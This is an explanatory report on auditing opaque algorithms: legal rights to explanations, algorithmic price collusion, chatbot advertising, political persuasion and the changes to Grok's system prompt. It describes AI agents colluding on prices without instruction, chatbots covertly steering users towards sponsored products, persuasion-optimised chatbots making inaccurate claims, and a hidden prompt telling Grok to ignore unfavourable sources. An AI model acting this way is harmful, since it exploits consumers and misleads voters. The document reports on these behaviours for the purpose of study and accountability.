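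The DOGE records partly support them. Fox conceded that the label "Craziest Grants", which is about as informative as a score, was subjective. The form letters, which were written by people, gave reasons other than the ones the two men had acted on.

One good reply is that lawyers could question Fox under oath about what he had meant, and his answers helped to decide the case, but they could not get a comparable answer about how ChatGPT had applied the term DEI. Another is that a model affects far more people. A prejudiced official harms only the people whose cases she handles, and someone she treats badly may do better with a colleague. When the whole country uses one model, everyone with the same unlucky combination of facts gets the same bad result, and there is no colleague whose different decision would show that something is wrong.

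*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that discrimination can be easier to detect in an algorithm than in an official. An investigator who wants to know whether an official would have treated a Dutch applicant differently has only the official's word and the statistics. With an algorithm, she can change the nationality in the file, run the algorithm again and compare the scores. She can also examine the data and what the designers set the system to predict, both of which people chose and can answer for.

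Opacity can remove evidence of abuse, but using a computer can also create evidence that would not otherwise exist, as it did in the NEH case. Because Fox pasted the answers into a spreadsheet, McMahon could quote the question and the answer for one grant after another. She had no such exact record of the judgements he made in his own head.

Kleinberg and his co-authors say, however, that this holds only if the law makes operators keep the records and let investigators test the system. The American government left ChatGPT out of its first submission to the court, and the Dutch authority blacked out its files. Rerunning a commercial chatbot is also less reliable than rerunning a fixed model, because its maker may have replaced it since. The advantage is real, but only for people who have access, so a parent who has only a letter can learn no more from an algorithm that would be easy to examine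 than from an official who will not talk.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law gives that parent some help. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". When Müller wrote in 2020, people still disagreed about how far this amounted to a right to an explanation and whether anyone could enforce it. The EU's Court of Justice has since settled much of that disagreement.

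Companies had relied on a gap in the rules on automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

The ruling on explanations came on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she wanted to know how the company had reached it. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The company might meet the requirement by telling her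 how far different data about her would have changed the result. If it claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a regulator or a court, which would weigh the secret against her rights.

These rulings concerned private companies, but the GDPR also applies to most public bodies. National law can restrict the right for purposes such as tax and public security. More importantly, the right covers only fully automated decisions and scores that largely settle the outcome. A tax authority could argue that its model only selects files and that an official decides. Whether that argument succeeds should depend on what the official really does, which the parent may be unable to find out.

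The EU's AI Act contains another right that would fit the Dutch case better. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many that help decide on public benefits, and it applies even when the computer does not decide alone. A person seriously harmed by a decision made with such a system can ask the authority what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act takes effect in stages, so the GDPR is the safer basis for a request today.

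Americans have no general equivalent. Abiri points to a 2024 White House memorandum that required federal agencies to provide notice, human consideration and a remedy when AI affected people's rights. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025, the same week DOGE sent its letters, though the new version kept some safeguards for the highest-impact uses.

The kind of explanation that the Court of Justice described is practical because an operator can give it without understanding its own network, just by changing the data and running the system again. But for most refusals, many different changes would each have reversed the result, and the operator chooses which to mention. A tax authority could truthfully tell a mother that a higher income would have kept her below the threshold, and leave out that a Dutch passport would have done the same.

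## Prices, rankings and recommendations that outsiders cannot check

A family that loses a benefit gets a letter, but people who overpay for petrol or a flat usually never find out, because they can't see what the price would have been if the sellers had competed harder. Competition is supposed to protect them, since a seller who charges too much should lose customers to a cheaper one. Pricing software may let sellers escape that pressure without speaking to each other.

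### How a program learns not to undercut

Economists long suspected that learning programs could collude on prices, and Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave the best-known demonstration in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. They simulated a market with two firms and let a simple program set each firm's price repeatedly. The programs used Q-learning, which needs no neural network.

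Each program can choose among 15 prices and remembers only the two prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers. Each number estimates how much profit the firm will make, now and later, if it charges a certain price in a certain situation. After every period the program corrects one number:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

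Here α sets how much each new result changes the program's estimates, and δ sets how much weight the next period's profit gets relative to this one's. The researchers mostly used α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries a random price, and does so less often over time.

Suppose both firms charge a high price and each earns 18 per period. If that continues, keeping the price is worth 18 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 360. Now one firm cuts its price, takes some of its rival's customers and earns 24. The rival then cuts its own price, which leaves the first firm in a situation worth only 340. The first firm's cut was therefore worth 24 + 0.95 × 340 = 347. If the program's estimate of the value of cutting was 380, it falls to 0.85 × 380 + 0.15 × 347, or about 375. After six such cuts, with the other numbers unchanged, the estimate drops below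 360 and the program stops cutting, although nobody has told it to avoid a price war.

To check that the simulated prices depended on this kind of punishment, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in the next period, and in most cases both returned to the old prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the firm's overall profit more than 95% of the time. Most of the extra profit disappeared when the researchers made the programs give much less weight to future profits, or removed their memory of past prices. These checks matter because badly trained programs might also charge high prices by mistake.

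Calvano and colleagues measured the extra profit on a scale from competition to monopoly:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Monopoly profit is what each firm would earn if one owner set both prices. If the firms earn 18 each, and would earn 10 under competition and 20 under monopoly, then Δ = (18 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.8. They have captured 80% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel could get. In the simulations Δ ranged from 0.7 to 0.9. In the setting the researchers studied most closely, it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. (Δ measures profit, so it doesn't say how much more the customers pay.)

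The programs learned slowly. In the middle of the range of settings, they needed 850,000 periods on average before their behaviour settled, which would take about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Firms could train them in a simulation first, but much of what a program learns is specific to the rival it trained against. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then partly recovered, in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

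### Language models as price setters

A language model doesn't need those years of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set the price for each of two simulated firms over 300 periods. They told it in plain language to put long-run profit first, without mentioning cooperation with the competitor or that the competitor was a computer. The two firms ended up charging more than the competitive price, and the researchers report in the 2026 version that the result also holds for GPT-5.2.

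Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the model should do nothing to undermine profitability. Another included a note that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. The first version, which a manager could choose without intending this effect, led to much higher prices and profits close to the monopoly level.

The models wrote notes to themselves between periods, and some of the notes warned against price wars. Such notes can misdescribe what a model is doing, so the researchers tested whether the warnings affected prices. They went back to an earlier point in a run, replaced the model's notes with a warning about price wars, and let the run continue. Prices rose substantially, which is good evidence that the warnings can keep prices up. But only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war, so the aim of avoiding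 one is probably only part of the explanation for the high prices.

Models may also cooperate by dividing a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents did this when they sold several products and chose how much of each to supply.

Sellers in real markets differ more than the sellers in these experiments, which were usually near-copies of each other. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments with sellers that differed from each other. They used DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights are public.

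| Sellers in the simulated market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one that cares only about immediate profit | 10% |
| One agent with more data on its rival's past prices than the other has | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
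| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of the differences helped customers, and with five sellers the problem almost disappeared. But three sellers charged more than two did, and pairing a large model with a small one hardly helped, because the small one followed the large one's lead. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high when firms used different kinds of pricing agent, so researchers still dispute how much variety protects customers. Variety would not protect customers whose local sellers had all bought the same software.

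Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market where competition should be fierce, because the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most of the older learning programs they tried ended up near the competitive price. Language-model agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they saw the full record of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every period. When they instead got a summary of past results and set a range of prices to draw from for the next 25 periods, they drifted down towards the competitive level. An auditor who knew only which model a firm used and what instructions it was given could therefore miss the features of the set-up that decide whether prices stay high.

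### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where software that sets petrol prices became widely available around 2017. The economists Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its prices. According to a summary by Keppo and colleagues, they found that margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted the software.

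That pattern fits programs that have learned to keep each other's prices up. If the software had only predicted demand better, a station should have gained even when its neighbour had no such software. The evidence is indirect. Some of the inferred dates may be wrong, and stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't in ways that are hard to correct for. Nobody outside the companies could examine the programs, so the economists could not force a price cut, as Calvano's group did, to see whether the rival program punished it.

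### A cartel with no agreement

American law forbids any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade, and European law forbids agreements and concerted practices. Two sellers who watch each other's prices and separately decide not to cut their own are generally within the law, and a court could hardly order them to ignore what a competitor charges. Calvano and colleagues say authorities have been lenient partly because they think people rarely manage to collude without talking. Programs may be better at this, and the ones the researchers studied left "no trace whatever of concerted action".

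A court that obtained a Q-learning program could at least find out what it does, because the program's table gives its response to every possible price. Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities demand such programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market. A language model is much more opaque because it has no such table. To test one fairly, an authority would also have to copy its instructions, its memory and the data it received, and run it many times because its answers vary.

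Keppo and colleagues conclude that authorities should look at prices, not the reasoning behind them, as they already must with human executives whose thoughts they can't read. The suggestion is sensible but much easier to follow in a laboratory, where the researchers know the competitive price because they invented the market. A regulator has to estimate that price, and a company accused of charging too much can always point to rising costs or strong demand.

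Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, warned firms in a speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance". He is right that a firm should understand its pricing software, but a prosecutor would still need to prove an agreement. Fish and colleagues also cite contrary advice from a prominent law firm, which told clients to disclose nothing publicly about their pricing algorithms because an authority might treat disclosure as a signal to competitors. Competition law can therefore give even an honest company a reason to keep its pricing methods secret.

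### RealPage and the rents

Prosecutors have had more success where the sellers shared a supplier. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants and state and federal authorities alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data, which the software used to push up the rents they all charged. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used the software for about a third of the one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham. The landlords did not need to talk to each other if they all dealt with RealPage. But unlike two separate learning programs, this arrangement involved contracts and data transfers that lawyers could cite as evidence.

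In May 2026, a federal judge approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage, which requires the company to stop using confidential information from unaffiliated landlords to calculate rents but includes no admission of wrongdoing. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* also reported that North Carolina was continuing its own case. Tenants settled too, and in October a judge in Tennessee gave final approval to deals worth about $360 million, according to Monterose (2026), in *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. The deals cover people who rented in buildings licensed for the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The companies that settled deny the allegations, and the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, states that the court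 has not decided who is right.

These settlements leave the main legal question open. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that one expert called the tenants' deal "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing. It's also unclear how much a ban on confidential data will achieve. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, unequal access to data cut the price increase from 22% to 7%, which suggests that such a ban could help. But those data were the competitor's past prices, and landlords advertise many of their rents publicly.

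### Project Nessie

Amazon allegedly raised prices across the internet without an agreement or any shared software. The US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the company (FTC, 2023) describes a program code-named Project Nessie. Many online shops automatically match Amazon's prices. According to the complaint, Nessie predicted on which products these shops would follow a price increase, and Amazon then raised its own price. When the others followed, Amazon kept the higher price. It considered the risk worthwhile if competitors followed at least 20% of the time.

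The FTC says Amazon itself calculated that Nessie made it over $1 billion in extra profit from 2016 to 2018. In April 2018 alone, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices set by Nessie. Amazon allegedly paused Nessie during Prime Day sales and the Christmas season, when the press and customers paid more attention, and turned it on and off at least eight times before stopping in 2019.

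Amazon told Fortune (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie, an old tool. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case*, Amazon says Nessie was meant to stop automatic price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. That could be true of some products, but it is hard to reconcile with the FTC's claim that Nessie raised prices on products Amazon was already selling at a profit. No court has yet decided which account is correct.

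The agency got around the lack of an agreement by charging Nessie as an "unfair method of competition", which one company can commit by itself. The trial is scheduled for late March 2027, and in October 2026 the judge refused to postpone it (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*). A week later Amazon asked the judge to drop the Nessie claims (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). In late November both sides were still arguing about what the trial should cover.

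If the allegations are true, Amazon knew exactly what Nessie was for and chose to keep it secret. Investigators got past that secrecy by ordinary means, using the company's internal records. Their complaint quotes an internal finding that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price" and a senior executive who asked in 2022 about switching "our old friend Nessie" back on. If a language model had developed the same pricing strategy without being told to, there might be no such messages to find.

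### Personalised prices and new laws

Anyone who looked could see Nessie's prices. With personalised pricing, a seller sets a price for a particular customer based on what it knows about her. If an airline asks one traveller for $200 and another for $240 for the same seat, each sees only her own price, so neither sees a reason to complain. Personalisation may help poorer customers if they get the lower price, but a seller can also charge more to someone whose data suggest that she is in a hurry.

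Outsiders can uncover such differences if they work together. In late 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, and its partners asked hundreds of volunteers to look up the same groceries at the same time on the delivery service Instacart. Many saw different prices for the same item. Instacart said the differences came from random tests that didn't use personal data, and soon ended the tests. The volunteers had no way to check that explanation. Delta Air Lines met similar suspicion when it said it was using AI to help set some of its domestic fares. It denied basing prices on individuals' personal data.

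Since November 2025, New York has required most sellers who personalise prices to display the sentence "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". A customer who reads the notice learns that the price was personalised, but still can't tell whether her data raised or lowered it, or by how much.

Other new laws deal with shared pricing software. Since January 2026, California has banned using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, as well as pressuring others to adopt the algorithm's recommended prices. The law also makes such cases easier to bring, because a plaintiff's first filing no longer has to rule out that the firms acted independently. A New York law aimed at software that coordinates rents took effect in December 2025, and RealPage sued to block it, arguing that it restricts free speech.

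These laws fit the RealPage case well but would do little about pricing like that in the experiments by Calvano and Fish and their colleagues, where sellers shared no data except public prices. California's definition covers a pricing method that two or more parties use with competitors' data, and the law still requires an agreement or pressure. Two shops that separately bought language-model agents and told them to maximise profit might satisfy neither condition.

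### Rankings and shopping assistants

The order in which a company shows products can also cost customers money. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for placing its own price-comparison service above competing ones in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024. Investigators examined data from around 1.7 billion searches. A shopper who saw Google's service at the top could reasonably have assumed it was the most useful result.

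Sometimes the businesses that pay for a place in the ranking can't check it either. In 2026 the FTC and 22 states accused Amazon of secretly manipulating the auctions where sellers bid for prominent placement of their products. *How FTC's $20B Amazon Suit May Shake Up Ad Enforcement* (Mon, 2026) puts the alleged cost at more than $20 billion for about 1.2 million advertisers over six years, or around $17,000 each on average.

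In the auction that Amazon had long used, the winner usually paid less than its own bid. Suppose the two highest bids for a click are $2.00 and $1.20, and the winner pays the second, $1.20. Officials say that Amazon, which could see both bids, began to insert its own between them. If it inserted $1.80, the winner would pay 50% more and would probably assume that a competitor had bid that much. Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock On Track For Worst Day In Over A Month*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Amazon allegedly raised the minimum price in 70–80% of auctions in recent years. Amazon's public page for advertisers said that "reserve pricing" might affect their costs, but no advertiser could have worked out from this what had happened to a particular bid. No court has yet tested the allegations.

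A shopper can scroll past the first few search results, but a chatbot that recommends one product and explains why it suits her gives her less to compare. Experiments suggest that shoppers seldom notice when somebody has paid for the recommendation. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had 179 people use a chatbot that showed no advertising, labelled advertising or unlabelled advertising worked into its answers. The participants struggled to spot the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned what the chatbot was doing, they found it manipulative.

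In a larger study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro had about 2,000 people pick an e-book with help from either a search engine or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The search engine gave sponsored books better positions, but its users picked one about 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. People using a chatbot that tried to persuade them picked one about 61% of the time. Most people didn't notice the steering, and adding a "sponsored" label made no significant difference. People may be more careful when choosing a mortgage than a cheap, harmless e-book, but the result still casts doubt on laws that rely on labels.

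Like an auditor looking for a secret loyalty, someone testing a shopping assistant outside an experiment doesn't know whose interests to check for. She would need to see the company's contracts and the hidden instructions it gives the model.

Those records would settle the matter if the company had told its assistant to favour a sponsor, but they might not if it had trained the assistant on a score that rewarded sales. The assistant might then learn to favour the products that pay the highest commission, or to leave out the drawbacks of expensive ones, and the company could truthfully say it had never told the assistant to favour anyone.

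## Influence on voters through chatbots and feeds

An assistant that can talk a shopper into buying a sponsored book might also talk a voter into supporting a candidate. A company can influence a voter through a chatbot that argues with her until she changes her mind, or through a social media feed that selects which posts she sees and leaves her to draw her own conclusions. In both cases she sees only the result, and the company can change the instructions or ranking rules behind it overnight.

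### What a conversation can do

Some of the largest experiments on persuasion by chatbots took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected almost 77,000 responses for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. People rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for the statement, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

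Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, while those told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. With GPT-4o, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36–42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in American experiments that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

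Tailoring a chatbot's arguments to what it knows about each person, a tactic many people fear, added less than one point to its persuasive effect. Training mattered more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, which is more than the 3.2 points the researchers expected from using 100 times as much computation as the leading models. They could not explain the difference between the two versions because OpenAI keeps its training methods secret. People outside large companies can also build persuasive chatbots. The researchers had a small, freely available model write 12 candidate replies at each turn and a second model pick the most persuasive, which made the small model about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

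Opinions about candidates seem harder to move than opinions about issues, at least in a bitter contest. A team led by Hause Lin had chatbots promote candidates before three national elections, in experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025 and summarized in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron 2026). The US experiment involved about 2,300 people and took place two months before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that discussed policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump version moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

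Those points measure warmth towards a candidate, and a voter can warm to a candidate without voting for him. When the researchers asked how people would vote, about one in 25 had switched in the United States and one in ten in Canada and Poland, according to The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*. About a third of the American effect remained after a month. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). A voter who thinks she is getting neutral advice might be less careful.

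A third set of experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI models still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Practising against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve the debaters' results.

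The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. Before that, it had written 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. It seems to have won by making more claims, about 37 in a conversation compared with about 12 when it was slowed down.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, between five and ten months after most of the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. One conversation in spring would therefore do little for a candidate in November. A conversation in the last week of a campaign could do more. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

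### More claims, less truth

In the British experiments of 2025, methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts to argue, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. The researchers estimated that a chatbot built for maximum persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% in the experiments.

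Lying did not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 studies, suggests that a model pushed to give more and more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones. This is another example of the imperfect score problem, because a campaign that trains a chatbot to change minds may get one that misleads people, although nobody asked for that.

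The errors may also favour one side. In all three countries that Lin's team studied, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts. Voters are poorly placed to notice such errors. In the experiments with debaters, how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false. The accuracy of a persuasive chatbot therefore depends mostly on the company that builds it and the people who deploy it. Some models in those experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less, so a chatbot does not have to be inaccurate to persuade.

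### What a feed puts first

A feed does not have to argue. It predicts how a user will react to each post and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top. A much simplified version might use this rule:

score = chance of a like + 10 × chance of a reply

Suppose a feed ranks posts by adding the chance that a user will like a post to 10 times the chance that the user will reply. A calm post with a 12% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.12 + 0.20 = 0.32. An insulting post with a 4% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.80 = 0.84, so it appears first. If the company lowers the weight on replies from 10 to 1, the calm post scores 0.14 and the insulting post scores 0.12, so the calm post appears first. The user sees a different post at the top but has no way to know that the company changed the weight.

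Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, tested how such ranking affects opinions. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X, Elon Musk's social network, to either its ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, but their party loyalties didn't change. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists the ranking had led them to follow.

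That may explain why earlier experiments found so little. During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months, and their political attitudes hardly changed. An experiment that only turns ranking off will miss any effect that persists after ranking stops. But X and Facebook also differ in their users and algorithms, so both results may be right. The X experiment also does not show that anyone at the company wanted to favour conservatives. A system designed only to maximise replies and clicks could produce the same result if conservative posts attracted more of them.

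Researchers can also change a feed without the company's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds*, recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. A browser extension sent the posts in each feed to a language model, which identified those expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms. For ten days the extension moved these posts down for some people and up for others. Feelings about the other party became about two points warmer in the first group and about two points colder in the second, on a 100-point scale. The researchers compare this to roughly three years of change in the United States, but they did not show that the effect lasted. Their method lets outsiders test how a different ranking would affect users, but it doesn't reveal why X ranks posts as it does.

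### Grok's changing instructions

An owner can change a chatbot's politics even faster than a feed's. Before each conversation, the company gives the model a system prompt, a text that tells it how to behave. The company can edit this text in minutes without retraining the model. Grok is the best test case because Musk also owns its maker, xAI, and because Grok answers many questions publicly on X. Myers and Rosenbluth, in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, name it among the chatbots explicitly intended to reflect their owners' views.

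| 2025 | What Grok did | How people found out | What xAI said |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Followed an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Trump spread misinformation | Users got Grok to show its instructions | An employee had added the line without approval |
| May | Brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers on other subjects | Users saw the strange replies | Someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt |
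| July | Praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | Users saw the posts | An update had made Grok imitate extremist posts |

In February, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed the change on a new employee who had come from OpenAI. He said the company had reversed it as soon as people pointed it out. In May, someone who asked Grok about a baseball player's pay could get a reply about the killing of white farmers, a subject Musk had often posted about. Grok told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim that the killings were genocide. This was evidence but not proof, because a chatbot can make up explanations of its own behavior. The next day, the company confirmed that someone had changed the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, but did not say who. It promised to publish Grok's prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's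 answers around the clock.

Publishing the prompts helped a little in July, because after Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok, readers could see a new instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised. It blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours and included instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to fear offending people. It said the underlying language model was not at fault. Musk said that Grok had been too eager to please its users. These explanations are plausible, but outsiders could not rerun the system with and without each instruction to see which had caused the posts.

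A less conspicuous change to Grok that month is more worrying for voters. A user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and its answer was misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that the next day's version's answer was low fertility rates, a subject Musk often raises. The newspaper also put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, though some others had moved to the left.

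People noticed the worst episodes within hours because the replies were public and bizarre. A small change of emphasis in millions of private conversations would be much harder to spot, and a change made through training would not appear in a published prompt. None of the episodes proves that xAI built in a secret loyalty. Musk criticised the answer about civilisation in public, and the company called the other changes mistakes or unauthorised. But only xAI could investigate who had ordered the changes in February and May, and the public could not check its account.

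### Why measures of slant disagree

Detecting a gradual shift in a chatbot's politics requires measuring them, and the available methods give very different results. The easiest method is to give the chatbot a political questionnaire. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that models answer differently when they must pick an option than when they may write freely. Few voters ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, so the free answers probably matter more.

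Researchers can also measure political slant by asking readers. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge answers from 24 models. People saw nearly all of the models as leaning left, and even Democrats often agreed. But readers judge how an answer sounds, and an accurate answer may sound slanted if the facts favour one side.

Companies prefer to test whether their models treat both political sides equally. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test that gives a model matching requests from the left and the right, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. An AI model then judges whether the two answers are equally helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Grok 4 scored 96%. Grok had praised Hitler four months earlier. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias. These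 figures could all be correct, because a model can write equally good essays for both sides and still favour one side when a user asks a plain question.

Averages can also hide a slant. If a chatbot tells users of each party what they want to hear, its answers might score −2 for Democrats and +2 for Republicans, and the average of 0 would look neutral. Researchers at Princeton allowed for this by asking users to put the same questions to ChatGPT in their own accounts, with its memory of them on and off. Two AI models scored each answer from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans). Before the November 2026 midterm elections, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect. Afterwards the shift was 0.08, which could have been chance. One of the scoring models came from OpenAI and so was rating its own maker's product, but the other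 came from Anthropic.

A single test soon goes out of date, so MIT researchers questioned models repeatedly during the 2024 campaign. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes the study, which collected more than 16 million responses. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the models were "sensitive to steering" and that the traits they linked with each candidate shifted over time. Such records can show when a chatbot changed, but a new prompt, new training or new news stories could each have caused the same change.

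### The midterm elections of 2026

The Princeton researchers ran into this difficulty. They worked with about 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, before the election and again a week after it. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) gives their preliminary results. Before the election, when users named a priority such as the cost of childcare and asked whom to vote for, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. Afterwards, when they asked whom they should have voted for, it recommended one in 34 of 616 answers, mostly Democrats.

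ChatGPT's sources changed as well. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to such questions cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information, but afterwards none did. The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT was responding to the end of the election or to the past tense of the question, though OpenAI could presumably have told them.

A Yale study found that chatbots recommended candidates far more readily than in the Princeton study. It let about 2,500 regular chatbot users in 35 states ask whatever they liked in the weeks before the election. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. The most likely reason the two studies differ is that Princeton's users asked a fixed question with a single priority,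 while Yale's could explain themselves and press for an answer. In NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), all five chatbots first refused to pick candidates, but four produced a list when the reporter claimed to be in a hurry.

Plain errors may have done more harm than recommendations that match a voter's stated views, which aren't necessarily manipulation. NPR also reported on a test of seven chatbots in October, in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong. Claude told a Michigan voter that registration deadlines were later than they were. Anthropic objected that the testers had run part of the test through a technical connection that may lack some of Claude's safeguards, but the testers said the ordinary website gave comparable results.

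Few people may have used chatbots for election information. In a survey of 5,273 adults in October, Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) found that 8% were using chatbots for information about the elections, and 40% of those wanted suggestions on how to vote. But another survey, cited in Arab News' *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, put the share who had used AI tools for election information at two in five, so the size of the audience is uncertain.

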